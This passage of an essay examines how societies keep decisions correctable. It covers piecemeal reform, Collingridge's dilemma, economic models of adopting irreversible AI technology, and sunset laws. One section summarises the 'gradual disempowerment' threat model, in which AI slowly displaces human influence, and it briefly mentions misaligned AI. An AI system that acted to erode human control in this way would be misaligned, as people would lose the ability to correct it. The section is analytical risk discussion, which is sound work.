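| **Slow** | A trial speed limit | The build-up of carbon dioxide |
| **Fast** | An emergency law with an expiry date | Nuclear war |

Suppose a city lowers its speed limit in one district a year. It can compare accidents there with accidents elsewhere, and if the new limit does no good, it can put the old signs back within a week. Carbon dioxide has also built up slowly in the atmosphere, by less than 1 per cent a year. But much of it stays there for centuries, so even if all emissions stopped, the earlier climate would not return for a very long time.

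A parliament facing an epidemic might spend only two days debating whether to let ministers close schools. If the power expires after six months, a mistaken policy ends then unless members vote to renew the power, though children can't get back the months of school they missed. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, and no later decision could reverse those deaths.

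Whether a change can be corrected depends partly on what people do. The trial speed limit is not really correctable if nobody collects the accident figures, and neither is the emergency law if legislators renew it out of habit.

### The case for small steps

Econlib's *Fine tuning policy* quotes Popper's description of the piecemeal engineer, who may have ideals for society as a whole but does not try to redesign it as a whole. He makes small adjustments and compares the expected results with the actual ones, because he "knows, like Socrates, how little he knows". Popper also warned against reforms so complex that nobody can disentangle causes from effects. If a government changes one tax and employment falls, the tax is an obvious possible cause, but if it changes ten things at once, any of 1,023 combinations of them could be responsible.

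Many grand plans rely on a theory of where history is heading. The encyclopaedia entry *Piecemeal social engineering* explains that Popper rejected such theories because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can scientifically predict that growth. If people can also learn about morality, a plan for the distant future is out of date about values as well as facts, because its designers can't predict what later generations will discover about either.

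The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation. She might rank everything that matters, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, then rate every possible policy by how much of each it would secure. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and later repeat the process.

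This method does not require anyone to settle their values beforehand. According to the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a summary for students, Lindblom held that people choose their goals and policies together. A minister may not know how much unemployment she would accept until she has to choose between two budgets. That makes the method attractive to a civilisation that doesn't know what it should aim for.

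Lindblom also relied on the people affected by a policy to object, so that officials would soon hear about anything they had overlooked. But this safeguard works only for those who can complain, which excludes hens and future generations.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill groups Popper's approach with what the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism". MacAskill complains that it gives reformers no way to set priorities. This matters most when many huge problems arise together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence. Popper's method is also slow. If each reform takes five years to assess, five reforms in sequence take twenty-five years. Making all five at once would be quicker, but nobody could tell which had caused the results.

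A reformer could reply that she needs only one more rule, which is to start with whatever will soonest become impossible to correct. This would let her set priorities without a picture of the ideal society. But to apply the rule she would have to think about the very long run, and her view would then be close to MacAskill's own idea of viatopia.

Small steps can also lead to a local optimum, an arrangement that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. Sweden could not have switched gradually, because a road where a tenth of the drivers keep right is far more dangerous than one where everybody keeps to the same side. It switched in a single night, but could have switched back just as abruptly if the change had gone badly.

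A reformer who accepts only immediate improvements would never have made that change. She could avoid some local optima by encouraging different places to try different arrangements and copying whichever did best. This doesn't help when the whole world has to share one arrangement.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Popper's engineer needs to see the effects of each step before he takes the next, but with a new technology, the effects may not appear until he has taken many. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He added that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

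Widespread use reveals a technology's effects, but it also takes away people's control over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still taking shape, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life. By then, they depend on it. A city could have banned cars with little trouble in 1900, but hardly anyone then could have foreseen smog and sprawling suburbs. By 1970 the harm was obvious, and millions of people lived where they could not get to work without a car.

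Collingridge's remedy for this was to prefer decisions whose mistakes are cheap to correct; he did not think better forecasting would solve it. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work, he asked what it would cost to correct a mistaken decision, and called this the "control cost". If nobody knows the control cost, he recommended the option with low fixed costs, so that there is less to write off. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

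This kind of flexibility costs money. Suppose a country expects to need ten units of electricity capacity. One large plant would cost 1,000, while ten small ones would cost 120 each, or 1,200 in all, but the country could build them one at a time. If demand turned out to be half the forecast, it could stop after five, having spent 600. The small plants therefore cost 200 more if the forecast is right and 400 less if demand is half the forecast, so they are the better choice if the chance of that lower demand is above one in three.

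Collingridge would have distrusted that last step, because he thought that putting a probability on ignorance concealed how little anyone knew. His rule is to prefer options that can be stopped, but without at least a rough probability, it is hard to say how much more to give up for that ability.

He also noticed that a mistake can have effects that make it hard to detect. Energy planners who fear shortages forecast high demand and build plenty of capacity. Consumers respond to the abundant supply by using more, which makes the forecast look right. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Competition can have a similar effect, because firms or countries racing to perfect one technology stop looking at alternatives.

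Collingridge concluded that societies should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. Genus and Stirling find this hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for urgent, large-scale transformation. They suggest that small steps may add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains. They also fault Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people any real influence.

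### When gradual change removes control

In Collingridge's cases, society could still change course if it was willing to bear the expense. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the slow spread of AI could take away even that ability. They do not assume a sudden leap in what AI can do or a plot by AI systems to seize power. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
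2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all three need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one spreads. Wealth buys political influence, for example, which can bring more wealth.
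6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps cannot even feed themselves.

The argument depends most on the idea that people have influence because others need them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so firms have had to please people who work. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that can live on oil revenue instead tend to listen less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect tax revenue from AI companies to have the same effect. Cultures have needed living members, so a belief that destroyed everyone who held it usually disappeared with them, but an ideology carried by machines could survive without those people.

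People might notice and object, but firms that kept strict human oversight would probably lose business to those that did not. Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people would no longer need wages, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

The loss might also be hard to notice. People could grow richer in absolute terms, and human art could flourish, while people made a shrinking share of decisions. If that share fell by 3 per cent a year, it would halve in 23 years, and no single year would seem like the time to intervene.

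*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds the economic part of this unconvincing. If nobody earned wages, the income would go to the humans who owned the machines, which would concentrate power but not disempower everyone. The heads of a few governments and companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were leading, and they would have strong reasons to agree on a way to keep control. The post therefore argues that the most convincing versions of the argument either end with a few people in charge or assume misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with the people it is supposed to serve. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

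This is only partly reassuring if the aim is to keep options open. If a few owners kept control, everyone else would still have lost the ability to correct mistakes. Ownership might also be less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot earn back what she loses, as a worker can. Formal authority can also outlast real power. The British monarch, for example, still approves every Act of Parliament but does not decide what is in it.

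The monarchy is an awkward precedent, though, because it did not lose its power simply through gradual change. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more generally that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and others to organise against them, possibly well before the technology arrives. Expecting the technology could be enough to provoke this conflict, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. He calls a social rupture of this kind a "social singularity".

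Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, which they think could fail because those who profit from AI would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to expect resistance to succeed. Resistance might also turn a slow change into a fast and violent one.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also objects that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that they could respond far better once it had begun than they can today, perhaps with the help of AI. The post takes this as a reason to leave most of the work until later. But it also tries to make the best case for the opposing view, in which people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The minority who want the truth keep losing ground. In that scenario,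 the problem gets harder to recognise as it gets worse, so waiting for clearer evidence would be a mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues propose to start measuring human influence now, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch is AI-generated.

### Drift without a decision

Hanson thinks culture began to escape its old limits long before AI. He doubts that anyone could lock in their values for ever, but in *Our Big Oops* he worries that values are drifting in a harmful direction that nobody chose.

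He regards culture as a product of natural selection, which works only if there are many different cultures and the unsuccessful ones die out faster than norms drift. He argues that both conditions held three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that rarely changed, and war, famine and disease soon replaced any that went wrong. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single culture shared by elites everywhere, and cultures now hardly ever die out. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for new norms.

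Technology and business methods still improve quickly because one firm can try something new by itself, whereas a couple cannot so easily ignore what everyone around them expects about careers, schooling and when to have children. Hanson suspects that such norms have long been getting worse. His main example is falling birth rates, and he mentions drug addiction and excessive regulation with less confidence.

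If this continues, he expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, until small religious groups with many children take over. He says groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would have 13 billion descendants in three centuries. But this assumes that their descendants neither leave nor start having smaller families in that time.

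A larger problem is that Hanson measures success by survival. A norm is maladaptive, in his sense, if the groups that hold it tend to die out, but it might still be right. Many of the peasant cultures that survived war and famine subjugated women, and someone who believes in moral progress will not regret every change since. Hanson answers that a lineage that disappears cannot achieve anything else it cares about. That is true, but its values can also spread to other groups by persuasion.

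Even if Hanson is wrong about which norms are harmful, he has found a kind of error that is hard to correct. Nobody decided on the drift, so nobody is responsible for reversing it, and if every society drifts together, none is left to show the others what they have lost. The long reflection has this problem too, because ten billion people who deliberated together for ten thousand years might end up with a single culture and nothing to compare it with.

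The remedies Hanson considers are unattractive. Dividing the world into many small, insular groups would restore variety, but it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection, but with consequences he calls severe.

### When slowness helps

Introducing a change slowly makes it easier to correct if errors show early, someone can act on them, and people do not come to depend on the change faster than they learn about its effects.

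Going slowly does not by itself reveal errors. The city with the trial speed limit learns something each year because it has other districts to compare. Without a comparison, a slow change can be harder to notice than a fast one, since people who grew up with the result think it normal. Growing wealth could hide a loss of influence, just as rising demand hid the energy planners' mistake.

To correct a problem, people must also be able to act on what they know. Scientists warned about carbon dioxide decades ago, but each government controlled only its own country's emissions and gained little by cutting them alone. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to correct, because the people with the most reason to object would be losing the means to do so.

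The last condition depends on several quantities besides speed. Suppose a society can give up a technology at bearable cost as long as no more than half its economy depends on it. The harm becomes visible once 30 per cent depends on it, and the government then needs five years to act. If dependence grows by 2 percentage points a year, it will have reached 40 per cent when the government acts, and the society can still turn back. At 10 points a year, it will have reached 80 per cent, which is too late.

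Here the slower pace helps only by giving the government time to respond. It does not make the harm visible at a lower level of dependence, and if the harm did not appear until 60 per cent of the economy depended on the technology, no pace would be slow enough. Some harms, such as certain cancers, instead take a fixed number of years to appear. If the delay were fifteen years, a society adopting the technology at 2 percentage points a year would be 30 per cent dependent when the first cases appeared, while one moving at 10 points a year would have been wholly dependent for five years.

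Detecting harm earlier and acting sooner can limit dependence as much as slowing the change does. If people noticed the harm at 5 per cent and the government could act within a year, dependence would reach only 15 per cent even at the faster pace.

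## How fast to adopt a technology that cannot be withdrawn

People may be unable to give up some technologies once they have started using them, however early they notice the harm. For example, nobody can recall a computer program that thousands of strangers have copied. Since 2023 economists have built several models, mostly with artificial intelligence in mind, of how fast a society should adopt such a technology without knowing whether the technology is safe. The economists reach different conclusions about the best pace, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its safety.

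### Three levels of use

Suppose a society can use a new technology at level 0, 1 or 2, meaning not at all, partly or fully. There are two periods, and the second is nine times as long as the first. With probability 0.8 the technology is safe and yields 1 per level in the first period and 9 per level in the second. Otherwise it is dangerous and loses 3 per level in the first period and 27 in the second. The society can increase its use but never reduce it. Going straight to level 2 yields on average

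2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4.

If the society will learn before the second period whether the technology is safe, even without adopting it, it should wait. It will then adopt the technology fully if it is safe and not at all otherwise, for an expected value of 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. This is learning by waiting, in which people find out about a technology as time passes, without expanding its use.

In learning by doing, people find out whether a technology is safe by expanding its use. If that is the only way to learn, a society that waits learns nothing in the first period, and adopting the technology in the second without knowing whether it is safe yields an expected value of 3.6. Starting at level 1 is better if it reveals whether the technology is safe. The society then gains 0.2 on average in the first period. In the second, it moves up to level 2 if the technology is safe, which adds 14.4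 to the expected value, and is stuck at level 1 if the technology is dangerous, which subtracts 5.4. The total expected value is 9.2.

| First step | Time alone reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Start at level 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Go straight to level 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the society could reduce its use later, it should go straight to level 2 whether it learns by doing or by waiting, for an expected value of 14.8. Being able to go back is therefore worth 5.6 to a society that learns only by doing, but only 0.4 to one that learns by waiting, because the latter can avoid adopting a dangerous technology in the first place.

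Real cases are less clear-cut. If waiting had only an even chance of revealing the truth, it would yield 9.0, slightly less than starting at level 1. An unreliable trial can still be worth running. If starting at level 1 had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the truth, it would yield 4.3, compared with 4 for going straight to level 2.

### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what can be learned by waiting to adopt a technology. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back and will suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of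 chatbots even after it was clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one lies ahead. Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster lies ahead, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it did. As long as no disaster occurs, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In the paper's worked example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one lies ahead, would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* is about 8 per cent, and after 40, about 3 per cent.

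Let *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ be what a sector produces with the new and old technologies, which improve at the rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. Let *η* be the chance that it could not switch back, *δ* the damage as a multiple of its output, and *ρ* the rate at which society discounts the future. If damage exceeds output, the sector should switch only when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

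The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens now and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by what the sector would lose from then on. Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones last.

In the worked example, the two technologies start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2 per cent a year. Society discounts the future at 4 per cent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors would be trapped. The condition above gives these dates.

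| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 per cent a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8 per cent a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

The faster-growing technology is worth trying sooner, but it should take longer to spread because its potential damage grows along with its abilities. Delay also matters less, because benefits that grow at 3.8 per cent a year lose little present value when society discounts them at 4 per cent.

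This surprising result depends a lot on how close those two rates are. A permanent loss that grows at 3.8 per cent a year has a present value of 500 times its first year's amount, while one that grows at 2.6 per cent has a present value of only about 71 times that amount. The result also holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. Where damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

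Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, with one of the most dangerous uses among the first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopt first. A regulator could instead temporarily ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors and allow it in the others.

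All this assumes that society learns just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this reasonable because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. That seems right for weapon design, which experts can study in a laboratory, but less convincing for effects on schools or elections, which depend on how millions of people behave.

### When people have to use it to find out

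AI developers often make the opposite assumption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to deal with the risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a planner who chooses how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, her chance of discovering this equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a trial in 5 per cent of the economy would have a 5 per cent chance of detecting the harm.

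Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the planner could learn nothing, she should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, *μ*, was below 25 per cent. If she can learn by doing and can also withdraw AI later, adopting it fully is worth

1 − 4*μ* + 0.9(1 − *μ*),

which is positive as long as *μ* is below about 39 per cent. She should therefore sometimes accept an expected loss at first in order to find out.

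If she cannot withdraw the technology, being able to learn from using it should make her more cautious when she is optimistic about it and more willing to try it when she is pessimistic. With a 20 per cent probability of harm, she would adopt AI throughout the economy if she could learn nothing from using it. If she can learn, she should start with about 69 per cent of the economy, to limit how much would be stuck with a harmful technology. With a 28 per cent probability of harm, she would not adopt AI at all if she could learn nothing, but should try it in about 42 per cent of the economy if she can learn. At 30 per cent, the experiment is no longer worthwhile.

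These first steps are large because small trials reveal so little in Gans's model. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small trials can reveal much more. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to a limited group of users, which they call beta testing. The chance of learning something rises steeply with the first users and then more slowly. For instance, a test with a quarter of the users needed to be certain of learning something might already have an even chance of doing so.

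They are mainly concerned that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. This would weaken the economist's usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm a product does to others. Suppose a developer would earn 20 from a release and expects it to do 5 of harm, while the regulator expects 50. A tax on the actual harm, collected afterwards, would not stop the release, because the developer expects to pay only 5.

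The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm she expects. But to get the size of the test right, she would also have to correct for the developer's optimism about what the test will find. She can't observe that optimism, and if she asks, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After the test, she approves the system or has it withdrawn. This produces the best result even if she doesn't know what the developer believes.

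They mention that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before deploying it more widely. This shows that companies sometimes test voluntarily, as the paper's model predicts, but it doesn't show that they test in the way society would want. In the paper's model, an unregulated developer tests on too many people and then releases some systems that it should withdraw.

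The two-stage rule relies on being able to withdraw the technology, but a test can be useful even when release is irreversible. In the three-level example, starting with a trial at level 1 has more than twice the expected value of going straight to level 2, even though the trial is irreversible, because a society that has discovered the danger can still decline to go further. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period doesn't count and a test would have no use.

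### A speed limit

In practice people learn in both ways, and one may depend on the other. Some side effects might appear only after many people had used a technology for several years, so neither a long wait nor a brief mass release would reveal them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for this. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), dealt only with learning by doing and recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a strict quota on experiments.

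In the new model, a company decides in each period how far to expand a technology, and can never shrink it. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company also prefers good technology to bad, but it is too eager to expand it, because it bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain. If society gets *v*, the company gets *g*(*v*), where *g*(0) = 0 and *g* is increasing and convex, so its slope never falls as *v* rises. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how the company learns.

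Suppose such a company controls the technology with three levels. It receives the whole gain if the technology is safe but bears only a tenth of the harm if it is dangerous. Even if time alone would reveal whether it is safe, the company expects a payoff of 14.8 from going straight to level 2 and 14.4 from waiting. It therefore goes ahead, and society's expected payoff is 4 instead of 14.4.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far she would expand the technology if she ran it herself with the information she has, and the company may not go beyond that level. The company pays nothing to operate within the limit and cannot pay to exceed it. The limit changes as the regulator learns. In the three-level example, if she learns whether the technology is safe simply as time passes, the limit is 0 in the first period and rises to 2 in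 the second if the technology has proved safe. If she can learn this only from the technology's use, the limit starts at 1 and then either rises to 2 or stays at 1.

Their first theorem is that no rule guarantees society more in the worst case than the speed limit does, however the company learns and however over-eager it is. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than letting her run the technology herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees that much even if the company goes more slowly than the limit allows, which it may do because it has learned something discouraging or because it wants to keep its use low in case bad news arrives later. If an over-eager company expects to gain by holding back, society can expect to gain too.

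The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to her rule. If the company expects her to give in later, it may try to make her do so. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when there are finitely many levels, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to replace along the way. The others would at some point reward the company for moving closer to the limit, and she would later do better to cancel that reward so that the company would stop sooner if it received bad news.

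The guarantee is for the worst case, and in better cases the limit can delay a useful technology. If the company knew that the technology was safe, going straight to level 2 would yield 20, but a limit of 0 in the first period would reduce this to 18. The regulator can't rely on the company's assurance that the technology is safe, because an over-eager company would say the same if it were unsure.

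The theorems also assume that the regulator can observe how far the company has gone and can enforce the limit. She and the company must start with the same probabilities, and she must know how good or bad each level would be for society if the technology turned out safe or dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. When they extend the model to cases where people can use the extra time to make a technology safer, a speed limit is still the best rule.

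In June 2026 they wrote that, in hindsight, a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But a good outcome is weak evidence that a risk was worth taking. In the three-level example, going straight to level 2 turns out well four times in five, even though waiting is worth more than three times as much if it reveals the truth.

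### How much risk to accept

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model maximises only average output, so a large enough profit can make up for any danger. This is hard to accept when the danger is extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for greater wealth.

In his simplest model, society runs a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year brings a risk *m* of extinction. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, for people who consume *c*. Society should keep the AI running as long as

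*v*(*c*) < *g*/*m*.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars and yearly consumption at about 40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. He assumes growth of 10 per cent a year and, for illustration, a risk of 1 per cent, so *g*/*m* is 10. The AI is worth starting because this is greater than *v*. But as people grow richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and once *v* reaches 10 they should stop.

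How soon this happens depends on *γ*, the measure used earlier of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2 per cent |

If the risk were 2 per cent a year, *g*/*m* would be 5, and society should never start the AI for any of these values of *γ*. The turning point is a risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is, not what anyone should do.

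When *γ* is above 1, even unlimited wealth can't justify a large risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. With *γ* at 2, his figures put that limit only a sixth above the quality of life of the average American today. People should then refuse a single gamble on infinite wealth if the chance of extinction is more than one in seven. Poorer people have more to gain, so with the same *γ*, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 4 per cent a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 per cent.

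Longer lives change the calculation because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduced death rates, large existential risks could be acceptable even to people who hardly discount the future. This conclusion, like Bostrom's comparison to surgery, is less persuasive to someone who also counts the people who would never be born.

Jones treats the yearly risk as known, so nobody in his model can gain by learning about it, but his figures suggest that learning would be very valuable. Suppose *γ* is 1 and the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent a year. If society doesn't know which, it should run the AI for about seven and a half years, and its expected well-being would rise only slightly. If it knew the risk before starting, the expected gain would be about ten times as great, because it would run the AI for 40 years in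 one case and not at all in the other. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the choice of pausing to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that some pause was best for certain parameter values.

### What the models leave out

All these models assume that people will recognise harm when they see it, which is doubtful if the uncertainty is moral. Suppose a technology lets parents choose their children's temperaments, and everyone agrees about what it does but not about whether it is wrong. Waiting would not settle the question unless people thought about it and their thinking improved. Using the technology might even make it harder to judge, because people who had grown up with it might approve of it whether or not it was right. If a trial at level 1 always ended in approval, starting there and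 then moving to level 2 would yield 3.8, less than going straight to level 2, because the trial would take time and could not change the decision.

The models also have a single developer or a single regulator with authority over everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Lian and Schaab's work on how international competition affects a country's reasons to regulate, but leave this out of their own model. Rivalry need not lead to haste. Suppose two countries can both use the three-level technology, they can learn its dangers only by using it, and any harm stays within the country that uses it. If one country starts at level 1, it can expect 9.2, while the other can watch the results and expect 14.4. Each would like the other to go first, but if both wait for the whole first period, each gets only 3.6. If the harm crosses borders, however, neither waiting nor a speed limit of its own protects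 a country from another's mistake.

Harms that nobody has thought of are the hardest to account for. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is robust to ignorance about how the company learns and what it wants, but not about what the technology might do. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, quiet years are reassuring only because the planner knows how soon a disaster would be likely. If a disaster took 100 years to arrive on average instead of 20, its probability after 40 quiet years would still be about 14 per cent, not 3. The planner has no such average for a danger that nobody has imagined.

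Society can still reduce its chance of being trapped, whatever the danger turns out to be. Gans recommends funding several different designs of AI, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, since military requirements determined the early choice of reactors and designs that might have been safer were passed over. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, halving the chance of being unable to switch back halves the expected loss from adopting the technology, even if the probability of a disaster stays the same.

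## Laws, treaties and institutions that keep decisions revisable

A society can also get stuck with its own laws, including those it passes to control a dangerous technology. MacAskill lists ways to avoid this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), though he expects many of his ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful. One is to have every major new law or institution expire on a set date unless people vote to keep it.

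### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, written while France was drafting a constitution, Jefferson argued that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living, so a majority can bind its society only while most of its members are alive. He calculated this period from a French table of deaths, which implied that half of the people over 21 would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, and rounded it up to 19.

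The period gets longer as people live longer. If everyone lived to 81 and adults were spread evenly across all ages, it would be 30 years. At the death rate Bostrom imagines after a successful launch of superintelligence, it would be about 970 years. Jefferson's argument would therefore offer little protection against rulers who do not age. Someone who cares about correcting mistakes, and not only about consent, would instead set the period by how fast people learn. MacAskill suggests 20 years, or a term that ends once computers have done a certain amount of work, because a great deal could change in 20 years if AI sped up research.

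Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 60 per cent chance of wanting a law to end. The law has a 22 per cent chance of ending if all three must agree to repeal it, but a 94 per cent chance if it expires unless all three renew it.

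Good laws would lapse more often too. A law that each body had a 90 per cent chance of supporting would still expire 27 per cent of the time. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison feared that property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because most property rights depend on laws, and that people would fight over what should replace the old rules. If they didn't agree on a new constitution in time, the country might have no government at all. Madison also thought it fair to bind later generations to some debts, such as those from repelling an invasion, because they benefit too. He preferred to assume that people consent to laws they do not oppose, but he liked Jefferson's principle as a restraint on the living.

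By 1816, in a letter reproduced in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, Jefferson was asking only that the constitution provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years. If nobody used the opportunity, the old rules would presumably continue. This removes most of Madison's worries but gives up the advantage of automatic expiry.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) explains how it began. The United States was well ahead in the technology and wanted a quick victory in the space race. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they could not. In August 1964 they signed interim agreements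 that gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed veto, although important decisions also needed some support from other members.

The Europeans accepted these terms largely because the Americans promised to renegotiate them. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would put Europe in a stronger position later. The United States gave up long-term influence in return for speed and control over the first decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, the year negotiations for definitive agreements began. By then, according to a participant's account on the website COMSAT History, the organisation had grown from about eleven countries to some 69. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and took management of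 the system away from the American company that had run it.

However, the interim agreements had no expiry date of the kind Jefferson wanted. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required a conference and set a target of 1 January 1970 for the new terms, but it kept the old terms in force until the new ones replaced them. The members missed the target by three years, during which the United States kept its favourable position. It could have kept that position for longer by refusing to compromise.

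The United States did compromise, but an AI project might go differently. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if it expects its dominance to grow. Its partners would also have less reason to trust a promise of renegotiation, because they might have no bargaining power left by then. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive advantage. Partners facing such a member would be safer if the project's powers ended on a fixed date and they kept something the project needed, such as chip factories.

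### What happens when laws expire

Governments have used sunset clauses to make laws expire automatically. In Australia most regulations lapse after ten years unless the government exempts them or postpones the date, and an official review found that the system worked well overall. In Texas a commission periodically reviews state agencies. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits this process with saving 1.1 billion dollars since 1985, or 17 dollars for every dollar spent on it. The savings average less than 30 million dollars a year, so the reviews may pay for themselves without changing much.

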